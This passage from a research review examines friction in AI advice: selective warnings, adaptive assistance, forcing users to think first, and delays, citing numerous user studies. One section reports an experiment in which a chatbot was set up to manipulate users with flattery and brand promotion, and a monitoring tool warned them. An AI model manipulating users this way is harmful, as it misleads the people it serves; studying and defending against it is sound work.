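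The alert warned of a real danger but couldn't distinguish the patients who needed both drugs anyway. About 300 patients a year at the hospitals received both, sometimes for good reason, for instance because they had HIV. After the trial, the hospitals had a pharmacist call when someone ordered both drugs. A pharmacist can ask about the patient, which may take longer than a click but should mean that fewer correct orders are rejected.

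### When the system misjudges the risk

Any method of deciding when to interrupt people will make mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 20 with the stakes of the large invoice and 980 with the stakes of the small one, but it has to guess the stakes from the conversation. It correctly flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. If users take every prompt equally seriously, the net benefit is still $564, compared with $714 for flagging exactly the 20. But three in four prompts are false alarms, and if this cuts d to 0.04, the net benefit falls to about $70.

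Users may do worse on the four missed answers than if the chatbot had never used prompts, because they may take the absence of a prompt as a sign that an answer is safe. If this made them 16 percentage points more likely to accept wrong advice, the expected loss over the four answers would rise by $160.

Adding friction in some situations can also change what people do in others. Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, had 100 people answer multiple-choice questions on four subjects, with a button that revealed a language model's answer. One group had to click a second button to see the answer in any subject where they had beaten the model on a short quiz. A message beside the second button compared the model's average score with their own. People in this group asked for the model's answers less often, with no significant change in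 their accuracy. They also asked less often in biology, where nobody had received the extra click. Collins and colleagues suggest that the messages may have lowered people's opinion of the model in general or raised their confidence in themselves.

The quiz had only five questions per subject, too few to measure skill well. Someone who gets 60% of questions right on average would score at least four out of five about a third of the time. If the model was right 70% of the time, this person would then receive friction that discouraged them from using the model, even though it was more accurate than they were.

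Even a nearly perfect choice of moments can have side effects. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to treat patients with breathing failure, using 45 cases based on real ones. A model estimated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. For one group, the researchers used the known diagnoses to hide every wrong prediction, along with a few right ones, and showed the message "the model defers to you" instead. The other group saw every prediction. The table covers the conditions for which a prediction was wrong or hidden.

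| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the model deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians had ticked a box confirming that the model might still have predicted the condition, yet Jabbour and colleagues think some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have it. Every clinician worked without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the change, although it wouldn't easily explain why only one kind of error stayed high. A flag that leaves the prediction visible might avoid this problem, but the experiment didn't test one.

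A designer can reduce some of these risks by not letting the model that gives the advice also decide when to interrupt. A chatbot that overlooks a drug interaction may also class the question as harmless and so fail to interrupt when its answer is wrong. A fixed rule, such as a prompt for every payment above a set amount, applies even when the model misjudges the risk. But it can still interrupt the wrong people, as the Philadelphia alert did.

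### Adapting friction to the case and the person

Under the rule, each rejection of wrong advice counts as a loss avoided, but rejecting the advice avoids a loss only if the user's own answer is better. Suppose a chatbot has a 60% chance of being right and the user has a 40% chance. The chatbot's confidence is low enough to trigger many kinds of friction, but users would make more errors if they relied on their own judgement instead.

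Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore compared the person's chance of being right with the AI's on each case. Their 293 participants judged whether people in the US earned more than $50,000 a year from details such as occupation. Each participant did 20 cases unaided, then adjusted a set of rules that approximated how they decided. To estimate how likely a participant was to be right on a new case, the system applied their rules to similar cases with known answers.

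The researchers tried three ways of using the estimates. One showed the participant's and the AI's chances of being right. Another asked for the participant's answer first when the participant seemed more likely than the AI to be right. The third withheld the AI's recommendation in those cases and showed only an explanation.

| Assistance | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1% |
| AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
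| Both chances displayed | 75.8% |
| Participant answers first when likelier to be right | 76.7% |
| Recommendation withheld when participant likelier to be right | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time. All three methods did better than the AI's confidence alone, though the improvement was clear only when participants were asked for their own answer first (p = 0.027, compared with 0.078 for each of the others). Participants accepted wrong advice less often and right advice about as often. Withholding the recommendation sometimes deprived them of correct advice that would have helped them.

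This approach requires many similar decisions with known answers. It could suit a loan officer who assesses applications all day, but would be little use to a patient with one question about tablets, who would have to answer 20 others first.

Other researchers have adapted assistance to how much each person overrelies on it. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave people logic puzzles about medicines for sick aliens. In experiments with 159 and 316 people, those who accepted more wrong advice in the first half also tended to do so in the second. Under time pressure, people relied more on wrong advice when they saw it before answering than they did with the other forms of assistance. Friction is therefore difficult to use in emergencies, when interruptions do the most harm but people are also more likely to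 accept errors.

In a follow-up, *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making* (2025), Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues looked for a quick way to identify these people. They planted wrong advice on some puzzles and found that two of these were enough to tell, with 92% accuracy, whether a person belonged to the half who overrelied more. They then tested adapted assistance on 526 people. Those who seemed to overrely got no advice when the AI was uncertain and otherwise saw its advice before answering.

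With adapted assistance, these people were 3 percentage points more accurate than the AI, compared with 3 points less accurate when they always saw its advice first. Across all participants, though, adapted assistance brought no significant improvement. People who had seemed not to overrely mostly saw the advice straight away, and they accepted 41% of wrong answers, compared with 18% for similar people who got a random mix of assistance. Early experience of the system seems to have shaped how they used it, so a label based on two puzzles may soon be out of date.

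The gain for the first group is also likely to be smaller in practice, because the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when its advice was wrong. Planting errors would also be risky in a real service. A hospital could do it in a training exercise, but a chatbot shouldn't give a patient false advice about medicines to see whether they believe it.

Trust also changes during use. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) asked people to rate their trust in an AI out of 10 after each of 30 problems. Doctors accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Telling people why the AI might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8, reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23%. Telling them every time helped less. But Srinivasan and Thomason couldn't predict high or low trust well enough from people's behaviour alone, so a product using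 this method would need to keep asking users how much they trusted it, which is itself a form of friction.

A system can also learn from results which kind of help to give. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, describes experiments in which Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning to choose between a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer. The choice depended on the person's skill, how much they liked effortful thinking, and the AI's confidence. In experiments with 316 and 964 people, participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. Those who used the version trained for accuracy made better decisions than those who always got a recommendation with an explanation. A system for real patients would have to learn from real outcomes, which may take months to appear.

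### The objection that friction is paternalistic

Adults can decide for themselves how carefully to read an answer, and some will resent a designer who slows them down for their own good. Collins and colleagues argue that friction preserves users' freedom better than withholding the answer, since anyone who wants it can still get it with another click. *Unequal Uncertainty* makes a similar argument for the yellow flag.

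This reply works well for a flag or a click, but less well for the Philadelphia alert. Doctors there could still prescribe both drugs, but the procedure was awkward enough to delay treatment for four patients. A designer who claims to respect users' choices should therefore measure how often people with a good reason to continue actually do so.

The objection is also weaker when someone other than the user would bear the loss. If an error would harm only the user, the user is usually the best judge of how much it matters, so a designer could let people switch off prompts about small payments from their own accounts. An accountant paying invoices with a client's money has a much weaker case for switching them off.

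Friction based on a judgement about the person is harder to defend than friction based on the size of a payment, because the judgement may be wrong and the person may never learn of it. Ma and colleagues showed both chances to 59 participants, and 14 of them doubted that the system could estimate their ability. Collins and colleagues' message at least showed both scores, so users could see why they had to click again and could ignore the comparison if they thought five questions were too few to judge by.

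## Making users think before they accept

Interrupting people at the right moment achieves little if they can dismiss the prompt without thinking. A cognitive forcing function is friction that makes users think before they can go on. For example, before answering the man with the sore back, a chatbot might ask whether he expects ibuprofen to be safe with sertraline, and why.

The idea comes from medicine. Doctors may work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or make themselves rule out an alternative. These steps take effect while the doctor is deciding. Buçinca and colleagues, who applied the idea to AI advice, cite evidence that such steps improve diagnosis more than courses taken beforehand about common errors in reasoning.

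### The habit of accepting

Buçinca and colleagues explain overreliance with dual-process theory, which distinguishes quick, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Deliberate thinking takes effort, so people handle most decisions with rules of thumb. Applied to AI advice, the theory suggests that people form a general view of how good the system is and accept its answers on that basis, rather than judging each one separately. After ten sensible answers about medicines, a user may accept the eleventh without reading it closely. Adding an explanation may not prevent this, because people can take its mere presence as a sign that the system is competent.

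Rules of thumb are often useful, and Buçinca and colleagues point out that they are part of expertise. But accepting a system's answers out of habit is a problem when the system is wrong and a closer look would have revealed the error. A forcing function is meant to make the user look more closely. According to the cost-benefit account of checking, however, an interruption should help only if it makes checking easier or more worthwhile.

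### Choosing which ingredient to replace

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forcing functions with people recruited online and analysed the results of 199 participants. Participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to lower the carbohydrates in each one by choosing an ingredient to remove and then a replacement with a similar flavour. Each choice had about ten options, so random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

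A simulated AI gave the right advice on 75% of the meals. It listed the ingredients it had recognised, suggested four replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates, and explained each suggestion with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. On the rest, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most. If it missed the rice on a plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, it might suggest replacing the broccoli. A participant who compared the AI's list with the photograph could notice that the list left out the rice.

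The three forcing functions changed when participants saw this advice:

- **On request:** participants saw the advice only if they clicked a button. Earlier research had found that people sometimes resist advice they didn't ask for when it contradicts their own idea.
- **Answer first:** participants made both choices alone, then saw the advice and could change their answers. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to be curious about why the AI disagreed with them.
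- **Wait:** participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice.

For comparison, two ordinary designs showed the AI's advice and explanation immediately. One of them also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. Some participants worked without AI. Each person tried two designs, with 12 scored meals in each. The advice was wrong for three of those 12 meals.

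The table gives the results for the ingredient to remove. Buçinca and colleagues combined the three forcing designs, and also the two ordinary ones.

| | No AI | Ordinary explained advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, AI wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake, AI wrong | – | 27% | 26% |

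Forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points. People who stopped following the AI seem mostly to have found the right ingredient, since other mistakes hardly changed. Even so, people with a forcing design did much worse on meals where the AI was wrong than people with no AI, so the advice still misled many who could probably have chosen correctly without it.

Overall, people were no more accurate with the forcing designs than with ordinary explained advice. They did better with either than when working alone, but a person who accepted all the AI's advice would have chosen the right ingredient 75% of the time.

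The benefit was smaller for the complete decision, which also required choosing the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, people got both choices right 9% of the time with forcing, 3% with ordinary advice and 18% without AI. They followed the AI's wrong suggestions on both choices 26% of the time with forcing and 30% with ordinary advice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Forcing someone to notice an error doesn't give them the knowledge to correct it. Choosing the best replacement was hard, and people working alone got the complete decision right on only 17% of all meals.

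The results don't show which forcing function a designer should choose. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences between the three, but only about 44 people saw each design, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The designs also differ in how much thought they require, since people who have to answer first must at least choose something, whereas those who can ask for advice may do so immediately after thinking very little.

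### Who benefits and what people prefer

Psychologists call how much a person enjoys effortful thinking their "need for cognition". Buçinca and colleagues measured it with a short questionnaire and divided participants into two halves by score. The table shows the results when the AI was wrong, first for ordinary advice and then for forcing.

| AI wrong | Higher need for cognition | Lower need for cognition |
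|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| Got both choices right | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing users to think mostly benefited people who already liked to think hard, and warn that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence is clearest for the complete decision, where the improvement among the half of participants who least liked to think hard could be due to chance. Both halves clearly improved at choosing the ingredient, and by similar amounts (21 and 17 points). The researchers tested each half separately, which doesn't establish that one half gained more than the other.

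The half of participants who enjoyed thinking more were also more likely to follow the AI's wrong choice, whichever kind of design they used. They did better on the task overall, and the other half more often made mistakes of their own. So designers can't assume that people who enjoy thinking will resist bad advice without help.

Participants rated how much they trusted each design and how much they would like to use it often. Higher ratings were associated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. This may be because people who don't notice that they have accepted a wrong answer find the task easy and have no reason to complain. Buçinca and colleagues compare this with research in which students preferred passive lessons and thought they had learned more from them, but had actually learned more from active ones.

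The average ratings differed less than this correlation might suggest. On a five-point scale, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.78 for ordinary advice and 3.62 for forcing, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 compared with 2.64. Liking and trust clearly dropped only among people with a higher need for cognition, the group that seemed to benefit most from forcing. If a company let users choose the design, some users who benefit from forcing might turn it off.

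### Asking questions about an AI's plan

Many AI systems now write a plan, carry it out and produce a long document, rather than just helping with a single decision such as choosing an ingredient. A user who checks only the finished text may miss a mistake in the plan. For example, a plan for summarising a meeting might not include recording the decisions made. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about the plan would help people notice such mistakes.

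They gave 214 adults in the UK and US five writing tasks, each with a plan and draft that GPT-4o had written in advance. Two plans were sound. The other three had planted errors: an inappropriate step in an analysis of product reviews, a missing step in a reorganisation of council minutes, and irrelevant steps in a summary of a news article. Each draft followed its plan, including any errors.

Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready they were to use, and then saw one of four versions of the next screen:

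- **Assumptions:** participants picked a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed. They could choose from suggested answers or write their own.
- **What if:** participants picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- **Both:** participants answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
- **No question:** participants clicked a button to proceed.

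Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback, with a possible bonus for good feedback. Ghosh and colleagues counted feedback as overreliance if it accepted work that contained an error, and as underreliance if it rejected sound work.

Overreliance was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question (Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). For groups of this size, that corresponds to a gap of roughly 15 to 19 percentage points, unless overreliance was very rare or nearly universal. The assumptions group also judged the work more accurately overall than the what-if group, though the effect was smaller (V = 0.12).

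However, no version of the question reliably changed overreliance compared with asking no question. The study therefore supports choosing the assumptions question over the what-if question more strongly than it supports asking either one. It may also understate the effect of forcing people to think, because the group without a question still had to rate the work twice and write feedback, which ordinary software wouldn't require.

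Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model to account for differences between people and tasks. Its accuracy estimates were 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the group with no question and 58% for the what-if group, the reverse of the order in the simpler comparison. In the model, tasks with planted errors also appeared easier than sound ones, although participants had judged them less accurately. The researchers may have entered right judgements as wrong and wrong ones as right, which would explain both reversals. In that case the model would support the assumptions question, but they report these figures as accuracy.

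Asking both questions didn't clearly reduce overreliance compared with asking one or none. Participants found answering both more mentally demanding than answering the assumptions question alone (r = 0.12, a small effect). Ghosh and colleagues suggest that several prompts in a row may divide people's attention too much.

People nevertheless rated the pair of questions most helpful, again by small margins (r = 0.17 over the assumptions question and 0.10 over the what-if question). According to the paper's abstract, users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but their ratings of the two did not differ reliably. In interviews, 12 other people tried the single questions and the plain button, and 6 preferred the assumptions question and 4 the what-if question. A designer who chose the version people rated most helpful would therefore have asked both questions,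 without clearly improving users' judgements.

In interviews, one participant described skimming a draft and not knowing where to start checking it. The assumptions question led them back to a particular step, where they noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source document. Others reread parts of the plan or source that they had skipped. A forcing function that directs attention to a likely error may therefore help more than one that only reminds people to be careful.

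Ghosh and colleagues argue that finding assumptions suits reviewing a plan because the assumptions are already in its steps, whereas a what-if question requires people to imagine a different course of events. But GPT-4o had also written suggested answers to the assumptions question, which may have hinted at what was wrong, while the what-if question used a standard template. A fairer comparison would give suggested answers to both questions or to neither.

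### When thinking harder doesn't help

Forcing has also failed when the stakes were higher. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people used AI recommendations to make psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. Three forcing designs did not reduce the bias the recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

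One possible reason is that extra thought helps only if people have some knowledge or evidence to use. In the meal experiment, participants could look at the photograph and chose the right ingredient about half the time without AI. It may be much harder to tell from a case description whether someone will become violent. If people can't judge that themselves, a pause gives them little reason to go against the recommendation.

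The value of answering first depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a chatbot answers 80% of yes-or-no questions about medicines correctly, and its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. The table shows how likely the chatbot is to be wrong after the user compares its answer with their own.

| Questions the user gets right alone | Chatbot wrong when they disagree | Chatbot wrong when they agree |
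|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 70% | 37% | 10% |
| 95% | 83% | 1% |

The user who is right 70% of the time, for example, disagrees with the chatbot on 38 questions in 100. The chatbot is wrong on 14 of those and the user is wrong on the other 24. Since the chatbot is wrong in 37% of the disagreements, this user should check further. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time can usually reject the chatbot's answer when they disagree. A patient who can only guess learns nothing from the comparison, and might reject a correct warning because it contradicts the guess.

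Asking such a patient to look for evidence would be more useful than asking him to guess. The chatbot could ask him to find the sentence about ibuprofen in his drug's leaflet before it goes on. He would still have to think a little, but he wouldn't have to rely on what he already knows.

### Writing a response to a warning

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested forcing when an AI tried to influence people's decisions. They built AI Watchdog, a browser tool that monitors a conversation and warns the user about manipulative replies, such as flattery or brand promotion. The 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them towards a choice.

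Without warnings, people followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. This fell to 53.7% when the tool warned them during the task. When people also had to write a response to the warning, they followed 63.0%, which did not differ reliably from either figure. Two other groups learned about manipulation before starting, one of them with a forcing function. Neither group followed significantly fewer manipulative recommendations than people who had no help.

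With only 30 people in each group, the experiment can't establish that writing a response weakened the warning, but it gives no sign that the extra work helped. Users can see from a warning which reply to doubt, but not from a general request to think carefully. If the tool identifies manipulative replies well, the warning may already provide most of the benefit, and a writing task could distract people from their decision.

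People rarely marked a reply as manipulative, even in the group whose behaviour changed, and 80% of all participants marked none. A designer who judged a forcing function by whether users could identify manipulation would miss a change in their behaviour. Poonsiriwong and colleagues report how often people followed manipulative recommendations, which leaves open whether the warnings also made them reject good advice.

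Questions may still work better than statements in some tasks. In a 2023 experiment by Danry and colleagues, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people judged logical arguments more accurately when an AI phrased its assessments as questions than when it gave causal explanations or no feedback. Like the assumptions question, these questions direct people to a specific point.

### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

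A chatbot user may ask for ideas, facts and finished text in one conversation, so designers have tried adding friction to each exchange. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) built six versions of a chatbot and compared them with ordinary ChatGPT and with writing without a chatbot. They asked 24 people to write a paragraph of 50 to 80 words in each of the eight conditions, on topics such as nuclear power and genetic modification. After each paragraph, participants rated how much the writing felt like their own.

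| Version | What the user had to do | Ownership, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ChatGPT | Ask for help as usual | 2.00 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 3.00 |
| User Echo | Draft a response before the chatbot replied | 3.04 |
| Timer Lockout | Reveal the reply for 15 seconds at a time | 3.21 |
| Less is More | Work with replies of one sentence | 3.38 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 3.92 |
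| Elenchus | Work with a chatbot that only asked questions | 4.25 |
| Writing alone | Write without AI | 4.71 |

All six versions increased people's sense of ownership, but they also increased workload and writing time. People spent an average of 3.15 minutes on a paragraph with ChatGPT and more than twice as long with Think Multiplier. On average, people took longer with every kind of friction than when they wrote unaided, which removes one of the main reasons to use a chatbot for a short paragraph.

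After an interview and 50 sums, participants tried to recall what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for paragraphs written with ChatGPT, 0.88 for those they had written alone and about 0.78 for those written with Elenchus. User Echo was the only kind of friction that didn't clearly improve recall. Like the answer-first design in the meal experiment, it made people contribute an idea before the chatbot replied. But the chatbot then returned fairly complete text, which people could adopt without much further thought, so even if answering first makes people think, it may not make them examine the reply.

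People also sometimes spent their effort dealing with the friction. One participant padded prompts for Think Multiplier with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier text. Hold Reveal occupied both hands, so people had trouble scrolling through the reply. With Less is More, people typically sent about six messages instead of two, often asking for a thesis, a claim and then evidence. Those extra messages could lead someone to build an argument step by step, or they could be a slower way to get the same text.

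Whether friction suited the task depended on what the person wanted. Elenchus helped some people develop their ideas, but it asked more questions when one participant, who had already chosen an argument, wanted supporting information. Some participants wanted to turn friction on and off. Chen and Gero's example of voluntary friction is ChatGPT's Study Mode, introduced in July 2025, which has the user work through a problem in steps. Voluntary friction may suit learners who know they want to practise, but it can't protect a user who doesn't realise that an answer needs checking.

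Greater ownership could make people check text less carefully, if they are less willing to question what they regard as their own. Chen and Gero didn't test this. They chose topics that required no outside facts and didn't measure whether people accepted wrong advice, so their experiment is about involvement in writing rather than appropriate reliance.

### Better judgement or less acceptance

The forcing designs made people better at telling right advice from wrong only if they reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. Buçinca and colleagues' overall results allow a rough estimate of both. The AI's advice was wrong for a quarter of the scored meals. With ordinary advice, people chose the right ingredient on 56% of all meals and on 8% of those where the AI was wrong, which implies about 72% where it was right. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing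 designs.

| | Ordinary explained advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when it was right | about 72% | about 67% |
| Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
| Gap | about 8 points | about 19 points |

By this estimate, forcing made people agree with the AI less often overall, but the drop was much larger when the AI was wrong, so they became better at telling right advice from wrong. Their sensitivity (d′) rose from about 0.2 to 0.5, which is still poor. These figures measure agreement, and some people who could request advice may have reached the same answer without looking at it. The 5-point drop on right advice is also uncertain, because it comes from rounded averages and nobody tested it.

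The estimate helps explain why overall accuracy barely changed. Per 100 meals, forcing added about 5 right choices among the 25 where the AI's advice was wrong and lost about 4 among the 75 where it was right. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and forcing had helped and hurt at the same rates, it would have lowered overall accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. Designers therefore have less reason to use forcing on every answer when the system is more reliable.

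Forcing users to think before they accept advice can still be worthwhile when the stakes are high. The invoice example in the previous section used this experiment's 16-point fall in overreliance, but assumed that friction would increase rejection of correct advice by only 2 points. If the increase were 5 points, a prompt on a $5,000 invoice would cost $10 instead of $4.30, still well below its $40 benefit.

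The evidence for better judgement is weaker in the plan experiment. People who answered the assumptions question had the lowest rates of both overreliance and underreliance, but the only clear difference was that they overrelied less than the what-if group. The conflicting statistical model makes even the direction of the effect on accuracy somewhat uncertain. Answering first also seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad in Ma and colleagues' income task, but there the system already had an estimate of when each person's judgement was worth using.

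## Slowing the system down

A delay is the simplest kind of friction to build, because the designer doesn't have to write questions or check answers. In Buçinca and colleagues' meal experiment, a 30-second wait did not do reliably worse than the other two forcing functions. If waiting alone makes people reject more wrong advice, designers could leave out the questions.

People who take longer tend to judge more accurately. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), a study of AI-generated disinformation, people correctly judged whether content was true 74.1% of the time when they took more than 34 seconds, and 67.3% of the time when they were quicker. But nobody made them slow down, and careful people may take longer anyway. The study presents this result as a reason to test enforced pauses and doesn't claim that they work.

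### Two hypotheses about delay

One hypothesis is that waiting itself reduces overreliance, because anyone who has to wait long enough will start to think. The other is that a delay only gives people time to think, so it helps only those who use that time to do so.

If users reject more wrong advice from a slow system than from a fast one, the extra time itself may have helped, or it may have helped only because they used it. A better experiment would make two groups wait equally long but give only one a task, such as finding a sentence in a drug's leaflet. If time itself helps, both groups should reject more wrong advice than people who didn't wait, and by similar amounts. If people have to use the time, the group with the task should do better than the group that only waited.

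Suppose people accept 60% of wrong answers when they don't think and 30% when they do. If one person in ten uses a delay to think, overreliance falls from 60% to 57%, too small a change for most experiments to detect. If a task gets two people in three to think, overreliance falls to 40%.

### Early experiments with time

In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) tested in online experiments whether waiting for an algorithm's output helps people judge it. They argued that fast responses suit a word processor but may be less appropriate when an algorithm helps decide whether someone should be considered for parole.

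The study's title can be read in two ways. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence for both: that delays help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, and that slower advice can seem more accurate because people take the delay as a sign of deliberation. The first effect would make reliance more appropriate, but the second would increase trust in wrong advice as well as correct advice.

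In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues gave people time after they saw the AI's advice. They treated overreliance as a form of anchoring, in which people start from the AI's answer and adjust too little because adjusting takes effort. In their first experiment, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a class. The researchers told participants the AI was 85% accurate, then reversed its correct prediction in 8 of the 36 test cases. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early.

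On the reversed cases, participants disagreed with the AI 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. On the other 28 cases, 7 of which the AI also got wrong, they disagreed about 10% of the time with either time limit. More time seems to have helped when people knew enough to see the mistake.

This result fits the hypothesis that time itself helps, but 10 seconds was barely enough to do the task. The experiment therefore shows that relieving time pressure helps, not that a delay would help someone who could already take as long as they liked.

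In the second experiment, with 479 people, Rastogi and colleagues gave participants more time only when the AI was less confident. They had proved that this is the best way to divide a fixed amount of time if extra time improves accuracy on low-confidence cases and reduces it on high-confidence ones. They also gave participants three facts about each student that the AI didn't have.

| Group | Seconds per case | Correct when the AI was wrong with low confidence | Correct overall |
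|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| Same time for every case | about 18 | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| Time varied at random | 10 or 25 | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| More time when confidence was low | 10 or 25 | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence displayed | 10 or 25 | 43.8% | 61.9% |

Extra time alone hardly helped people catch errors the AI made with low confidence. People who also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high caught more of these errors, but they still did much worse than people who had the same 25 seconds and no AI. The experiment had no group that saw the confidence level without the extra time, so the whole improvement may have come from showing the confidence level.

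Varying the time without explanation may also have lowered people's trust in the AI's better predictions. People who got more time only on low-confidence cases agreed with 84% of the AI's confident predictions, compared with about 88% in the groups with equal or random times. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that long pauses on the AI's weakest predictions made it seem worse than it was.

### Equal delay, with and without a demand

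In *Who Thinks First*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) made the comparison that distinguishes the two hypotheses, though they studied writing rather than accepting advice. They asked 398 people to write at least 200 words on the four-day working week, using summaries of four sources. One group had no AI, and another had an ordinary chatbot that would write text from the start.

The other two groups started with a chatbot that offered guidance but wouldn't write the essay for them. In the "engagement" group, the chatbot unlocked text generation once a language model judged that the essay contained a position and at least one supporting argument. In the "matched-delay" group, each person was due to get text generation after the same delay as someone in the engagement group, regardless of what they had written. Their progress indicator replayed the other person's progress.

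Everyone then judged eight AI-written passages about the same sources, without AI help. Four were sound, and the other four misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion that it didn't support. The error rates below are calculated from the reported results.

| | No AI | Ordinary chatbot | Matched delay | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 98 | 94 | 107 |
| Minutes spent writing | 22.6 | 23.3 | 27.6 | 28.0 |
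| Prompts sent | – | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.7 |
| Share of essay matching the chatbot's text | – | 47% | 25% | 27% |
| Minutes spent judging passages | 21.0 | 22.2 | 20.3 | 17.4 |
| Flawed passages identified | 45% | 49% | 53% | 49% |

The engagement group wrote for nearly five minutes longer than the ordinary chatbot group, then judged the passages nearly five minutes faster. Total time did not differ reliably between any of the groups. When people in the engagement group spotted a flaw, they identified its type correctly 90% of the time, compared with 78% in the ordinary chatbot group. But they spotted no more flaws, and their advantage in identifying types was no longer reliable when Su and colleagues counted the flaws people missed.

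The engagement group sent 2.3 more prompts on average than the matched-delay group and judged the passages 2.9 minutes faster. Both differences were statistically significant. The two groups spent about the same time writing and reported similar effort. The engagement group was slightly less likely to spot a flaw, but more likely to name its type correctly (90% compared with 84%, p = 0.051). Requiring an argument seems to have changed how people worked, but it didn't clearly make them better at finding errors than a delay did.

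Waiting often did not produce engagement as the researchers defined it. Of the 60 people in the matched-delay group who received text generation before submitting, 38 had not yet written both a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written nothing. The group's other 34 members never received text generation. Twelve submitted too early, eight had been paired with someone who never unlocked it, and a timer fault affected the remaining 14. The group's low share of chatbot text is therefore hard to interpret, because more than a third of its members never had a chatbot that would write for them.

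Su and colleagues assigned people at random to three of the groups, then recruited the matched-delay group separately after those three had finished. Differences between the matched-delay group and the others could therefore partly reflect who took part in the later round. The researchers measured how well people judged passages afterwards without AI, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of delay stops people from accepting wrong advice when they receive it.

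### Whether a slow answer seems more careful

A delay could make overreliance worse if people take it as evidence that the system has thought hard. Tan and colleagues tested this with 240 US adults, who used GPT-4o for three tasks. Some did creative tasks, such as writing a slogan, and others did advice tasks, such as weighing a promotion against a new job. The chatbot waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before each reply, then produced text at the same speed in every group.

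On a seven-point scale, people rated the replies' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2-second waits, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20. They also rated replies as more useful after 9 seconds than after 2 (6.44 compared with 6.19). Because the same model wrote all the replies, the delay alone seems to have made them look more careful. The effects were small, though, and neither ratings of trust nor the number of prompts people sent differed reliably. Tan and colleagues didn't measure whether people became more likely to accept a wrong answer.

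Slowness can also reduce trust. Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020), in *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, found that people judged slow predictions by algorithms to be less accurate. They suggest that people think prediction is hard for humans but easy for algorithms, so they don't treat an algorithm's apparent effort as a sign of quality. Users might therefore see a pause before a forecast as a fault, even if they would take the same pause before career advice as a sign of thought.

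How an answer appears may matter more than how long it takes. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. The site usually showed answers gradually as the model wrote them, but sometimes showed a stored answer almost at once. When visitors picked a winner, the same text won 57% of votes if it appeared gradually and 29% if it appeared at once. Visitors were also 7 percentage points more likely to label it incorrect when it appeared at once. Because the text was the same, its reliability can't explain this difference.

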